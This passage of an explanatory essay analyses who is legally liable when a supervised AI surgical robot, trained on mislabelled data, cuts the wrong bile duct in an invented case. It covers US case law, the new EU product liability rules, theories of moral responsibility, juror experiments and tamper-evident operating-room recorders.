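The link between the labels and the cut is the hardest to prove. An expert could retrain the policy ten times with the wrong labels and ten times with corrected ones, then run all 20 versions on the video of the operation. If nine of the ten versions trained on the wrong labels would have cut the aberrant duct, but only two of the ten trained on corrected labels would have, the labels would be a likely cause. But this test requires the manufacturer's code, all its training data and a lot of computing power.

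The patient doesn't need that test to sue the manufacturer, because a robot that cuts the wrong duct is just as unsafe whether the cause was a bad label or that its training data lacked the variant. The labels matter more if the manufacturer later tries to recover its money from the model developer or the university.

### The surgeon and the hospital

A negligence claim against the surgeon would probably start with what the surgeon did before handing control to the robot. If the surgeon didn't check that exactly two structures entered the gallbladder, the patient has a strong claim that has little to do with robotics. If the surgeon did check, the claim depends on whether the surgeon should have stopped the robot in the 40 seconds between the clips and the cut. That is long enough to press a pedal if the screen showed which duct the robot had clipped. But if the robot had clipped the correct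 duct and then swerved to the wrong one 0.7 seconds before cutting, a surgeon who needed 1.5 seconds to react could not have prevented the injury.

The patient might also claim that the surgeon never explained the robot's part in the operation. Chappell and Teven (2023) argue in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* that surgeons should tell patients when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon does during them. They also want surgeons to admit that they can't know exactly how the software reaches its decisions.

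A German case shows the limits of a consent claim. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a hip replacement done with Robodoc, a bone-milling robot and predecessor of the TSolution One. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost, because the doctors had warned of the nerve damage that occurred. Bile duct injury is a known risk of any gallbladder operation, so a similar warning could defeat the consent claim in the invented case.

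A hospital may have to pay for the negligence of a surgeon it employs, but it is not liable for a robot's actions in the same way. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises a statement by a panel of English legal experts, who concluded that AI has no legal personality and that nobody can be vicariously liable for its actions. If the surgeon was careful, a patient in England would therefore need to show that the hospital itself did something wrong, such as assigning a surgeon who had never practised supervising the robot.

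#### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The best-known American decision on these duties is *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), from the Supreme Court of Washington State. In 2008 a surgeon removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done two such operations supervised by an experienced colleague, and this was his first unsupervised one. The manufacturer, Intuitive, advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three lower abdominal operations. Intuitive also advised tilting patients steeply head-down, but the surgeon did not do so because of Taylor's weight.

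The operation tore Taylor's rectal wall. He suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and lasting incontinence, and died about four years later. The surgeon, a partner, their practice and the hospital all settled before trial, so the jury judged only Intuitive. It found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

The Supreme Court threw out that verdict. Justice Susan Owens wrote that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. Harrison Medical Center had let the surgeon operate alone after two supervised procedures, while two other Washington hospitals required three or four. Experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures. The court also held that a manufacturer whose warnings are inadequate is strictly liable, meaning that the patient doesn't have to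 prove the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose the manufacturer in the invented case knew that its training data contained few aberrant ducts and told only the surgeon. A Washington court could hold the manufacturer liable for not telling the hospital, which might have required a scan of the bile ducts before each operation. But the law firm Morrison Foerster called the Washington decision an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow.

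The court in *Taylor* also accepted that a jury could consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, an event so independent that it ends the manufacturer's liability. This defense is weaker for a supervised robot, because a manufacturer that relies on a surgeon to catch the robot's errors can hardly claim that it could not foresee a surgeon sometimes missing one.

### The manufacturer and federal approval

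American product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. The robot in the hypothetical case worked as designed, so the patient would argue that the design itself was defective. Many states would require the patient to prove that a safer design was practical. The patient could propose a design that included a second check of the labels by surgeons, or one that made the robot pause for approval before each cut.

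A patient who sues over a robot's error needs expert evidence. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation, and the team finished without it. The patient blamed the robot for his later erectile dysfunction and pain. A federal court dismissed his claim because he had no expert to show that a defect had caused his injuries, and an appeals court agreed. *Mracek* and *Taylor* both concern a teleoperated robot, so neither decides how a court would treat a robot that selected the duct itself.

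FDA approval can block a patient's claim before a court examines the device's design. Federal law prevents states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from federal ones or add to them, and a court award under state law can count as such a requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance because the FDA had compared it with older devices without setting specific safety requirements for it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court barred claims over a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery because the catheter had premarket approval.

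If the gallbladder robot had premarket approval, the patient could still sue over a breach of FDA requirements, provided state law imposed a matching duty. The manufacturer might, for example, have released an update outside its authorised change plan. The law is less settled for robots authorised through De Novo, because a manufacturer could argue that the special controls for its type of device block some state claims.

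None of this protects the surgeon or the hospital, so the most demanding federal review can leave an injured patient with claims mainly against the people who used the robot, even when its design was at fault.

### The model developer and the university

American courts have not settled whether software supplied on its own is a product. If it isn't, the patient would have to show that the model developer was careless. The developer would reply that the manufacturer retrained the model, tested it and decided what it would be used for.

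The university could rely on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

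A surgical dataset records what people did, like a book, but engineers feed it directly into a machine. The university's position would be stronger if it published the data for research and described how it made the labels. If it falsely claimed that surgeons had verified every label, it would be much easier to argue that the university was negligent.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

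*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) would give the patient a better chance in a claim against the manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

The new EU Product Liability Directive needs national laws to put it into effect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), posted in November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as having finished this step. Ireland had not published a draft law when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared in early December. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

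Under the directive, software is a product whether it comes inside a robot or over a network. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer might argue that its robot injures fewer patients overall than surgeons do. The patient could answer that people with an aberrant duct are also entitled to expect that the robot won't cut it. The directive doesn't specify whether good average results can outweigh a predictable failure in 2% of patients, so courts will have to decide.

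#### Getting the evidence

Once the patient has made the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, under the German bill this could include design records, test materials and monitoring data, and the manufacturer might have to compile documents that don't yet exist. Courts can protect trade secrets while still using the evidence.

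The patient must normally prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but courts presume one or both in several situations. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

- **The manufacturer withholds evidence.** If it refuses to hand over the robot's logs after a court order, the court presumes a defect.
- **The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule.** This includes a failure to keep logs that the law requires. The AI Act's logging rule doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so before then the patient would have to find such a duty elsewhere.
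- **The robot obviously malfunctions.** The patient would say that cutting the wrong duct qualifies. The manufacturer would say that careful surgeons also injure bile ducts.
- **The case is excessively difficult to prove.** The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals, the directive's explanatory introduction, mention innovative medical devices and machine learning as reasons for difficulty.

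This last presumption fits the hypothetical case best. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland, which could make the presumption easier to use in those countries.

The directive's disclosure rule covers defendants but leaves evidence from third parties to national law, so the patient may have trouble obtaining the university's internal records. However, an expert can download the open dataset and look for the wrong labels without a court order.

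#### Free software and data

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the model developer released its model on those terms, the patient couldn't claim against the developer under the directive, but could still claim against the manufacturer that built the model into the robot. If a company gave away a model to help sell its chips, courts would have to decide whether that was a commercial activity.

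The university is probably outside the EU directive even if it charged for the data. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not cover the content of digital files. Files that direct a machine to make an object, such as a design for a 3D printer, are an exception. Recorded surgical movements also guide a machine, but they don't produce an object.

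#### Mistakes by others, and later updates

Under the directive, a company remains fully liable when a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, so the surgeon's failure to press the pedal would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The directive's recitals also treat a user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. The manufacturer could still seek a contribution from the surgeon or hospital under national law. This rule is better for supervised robots than the American superseding-cause argument because the patient gets paid before the defendants argue over their shares.

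The manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. An experienced surgeon could have found the wrong labels by watching the recordings, so the defence would probably fail here.

Companies also remain liable for defects that come from updates under their control, including changes a robot learns by itself. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that any update made after the new rules take effect may bring an older robot under them. The directive supports this only for substantial modifications. Because it takes the meaning of "substantial" from product safety law, an update planned under the AI Act might not count. A robot sold in 2025 could then receive a new control policy in 2029 and remain under the 1985 rules.

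A hospital can also count as a manufacturer. If it retrained the policy without the company's consent, changed the robot substantially and put it back into service, the patient could claim against the hospital on the same terms.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission published a second proposal that would have helped with claims against the surgeon and hospital, which depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a summary of the proposal's progress, courts could have ordered disclosure of information about high-risk AI and presumed that a fault had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise.

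In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal withdrawal followed in October. National law therefore still governs how a patient proves that a surgeon's or hospital's negligence caused the injury.

Great Britain is also considering changes, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes a proposal for cases that are exceptionally hard to prove. The defendant could accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. If the defendant accepted, the patient with the cut duct might get a quick but partial payment without a dispute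 over how the policy worked.

### Does anyone deserve the blame?

A court can make a company pay without deciding that anyone there deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, and that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it does.

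Although nobody could have predicted that the robot in the invented case would cut this patient's duct, the manufacturer could have predicted that unchecked labels and rare anatomy would cause errors, and it could have tested for them. We blame a driver who ignores worn brakes even though the driver can't know where they will fail. Matthias's argument would be stronger if surgeons had checked every label, the robot had passed a large test on aberrant ducts, and experts still couldn't explain the cut.

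Sven Nyholm offered a different account in 2018, writing about automated cars and weapons. He argued that these machines collaborate with people who set the goals, supervise and can change the design, so those people remain responsible. This fits the manufacturer, which chose to sell the robot, and the hospital, which chose to buy it. It fits the university less well, since the annotator may not have known that anyone would use the labels to operate on patients. It also gives no way to divide the blame among dozens of people who each contributed a little.

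Madeleine Clare Elish warns that a person may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protecting the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

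In the invented case, the surgeon's responsibility depends on how much time they have. A surgeon with 40 seconds and a clear display shares the responsibility, but one who has 0.7 seconds and takes the blame is a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

In *The Bot is Up!*, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) propose that ultimate accountability for surgery with AI-assisted robots remain with the surgeon, who must always be able to override the robot. A surgeon in a focus group that Congdon cites took the same view. This rule gives patients one identifiable person to ask for an explanation, but it would be fairer if it applied only after the manufacturer had shown that ordinary surgeons could catch the robot's errors in time.

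### How jurors assign blame

Experiments suggest that jurors' judgments of a doctor depend on what the AI system advised. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who chose a drug dose after advice from an AI system. The patient was harmed in every version. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice than for following it.

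In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain case, about 73% sided with the patient if AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. The gap tended to shrink when participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

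In the hypothetical case, a warning on the screen before the cut could therefore count heavily against the surgeon. Jurors should also hear how often such warnings are false. If 99 out of 100 are false, the surgeon had a reason to doubt this one, and the manufacturer has to explain why its display gives so many false alarms.

The experiments closest to supervised robotic surgery involve cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake if only one had, but when both had, they blamed the person more than the machine. The surgeon who failed to notice the wrongly placed clip could therefore attract more blame than the robot that placed it, as Elish warned.

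Participants in all three experiments read short stories alone, and none of the stories involved a surgical robot. Real jurors hear experts, see the patient and argue with each other. The results are useful for predicting which facts will influence a jury, but not its verdict.

### Paying patients and preserving the evidence

| Proposal | What the patient must prove | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
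| Strict manufacturer liability | The robot caused the injury; in the EU, also that it was defective | The manufacturer | Disputes over what counts as a defect |
| Compulsory insurance | The same as without it | An insurer, from premiums | Insurers have no claims history to set prices |
| No-fault compensation | Treatment caused the injury | A public or industry fund | Little pressure on a careless company |
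| Tamper-resistant recordings | The same, with better evidence | Nobody, since this isn't compensation | Loss of privacy; may not explain why the robot erred |

The argument for strict manufacturer liability is that the manufacturer can do the most to prevent the error. Suppose the robot injures 0.3% of patients and each injury costs $200,000, an average of $600 per operation. If better labels reduced the rate to 0.1%, the manufacturer would save $400 per operation, so it would have a reason to spend up to that much on them. If liability didn't require a defect, most arguments about how the policy works would also end, but the manufacturer would pay for some injuries that no robot or surgeon could have avoided.

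In 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In the invented case, the hospital could be an operator. The patient could easily identify the hospital, but the hospital can't correct the labels and would have to recover any compensation it paid from the manufacturer.

Compulsory insurance ensures that patients still get paid if a start-up goes bankrupt. Jones and Bramstedt ask whether robots with legal personhood should carry their own liability insurance and appear in an international registry that tracks their performance, lawsuits and recalls. The insurance and the registry would both be useful without legal personhood, and because a robot owns nothing, someone else would pay its premiums anyway.

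New Zealand's national accident scheme already covers injuries from medical treatment regardless of fault, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensatory damages. The patient with the cut duct would probably receive help without having to identify who made the mistake. But if nobody investigates, the wrong labels stay in the dataset and other robots learn from them. A fund for robotic surgery should therefore pay for investigations and charge manufacturers according to their record. The EU directive lets member states use such funds, preferably financed without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

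#### A flight recorder for the operating room

All of these schemes work better with a reliable account of the operation. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. A surgical version would need to record:

- the camera images and other sensor readings
- the software version, the policy's commands and any changes the safety filter made
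- what the surgeon's screen displayed, including warnings
- each handover, and every press of a pedal or button

To make tampering visible, the recorder can link the entries with a hash, a short code computed from data:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous code, $\Vert$ joins the two, and $H$ is the function that produces the new code. If someone later changes an entry, its code and all the codes after it no longer match. A manufacturer that controls the whole record could recalculate every code, so the recorder should send the latest code to an independent organisation during the operation.

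The hash can't correct an entry that was wrong from the start. If the pedal's clock is half a second ahead of the others, a surgeon who pressed the pedal just before the cut will appear to have pressed it afterwards. Hospitals therefore have to check that all the clocks agree.

In the invented case, the recording would show that the surgeon had 40 seconds and whether the screen identified the clipped duct, but not why the policy chose that duct. The manufacturer also has to keep an exact copy of the policy and its training data so that an expert can investigate the choice by running the policy again on the same images and testing the effect of the labels.

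Surgeons may object to a device that records every mistake they make, and the video is also part of the patient's medical history. Rules could allow only the patient, the people under investigation and an independent investigator to see it. The manufacturer shouldn't be the only one with a copy, because the EU's presumption against a manufacturer that withholds its records doesn't help a patient whose claim is against the surgeon.
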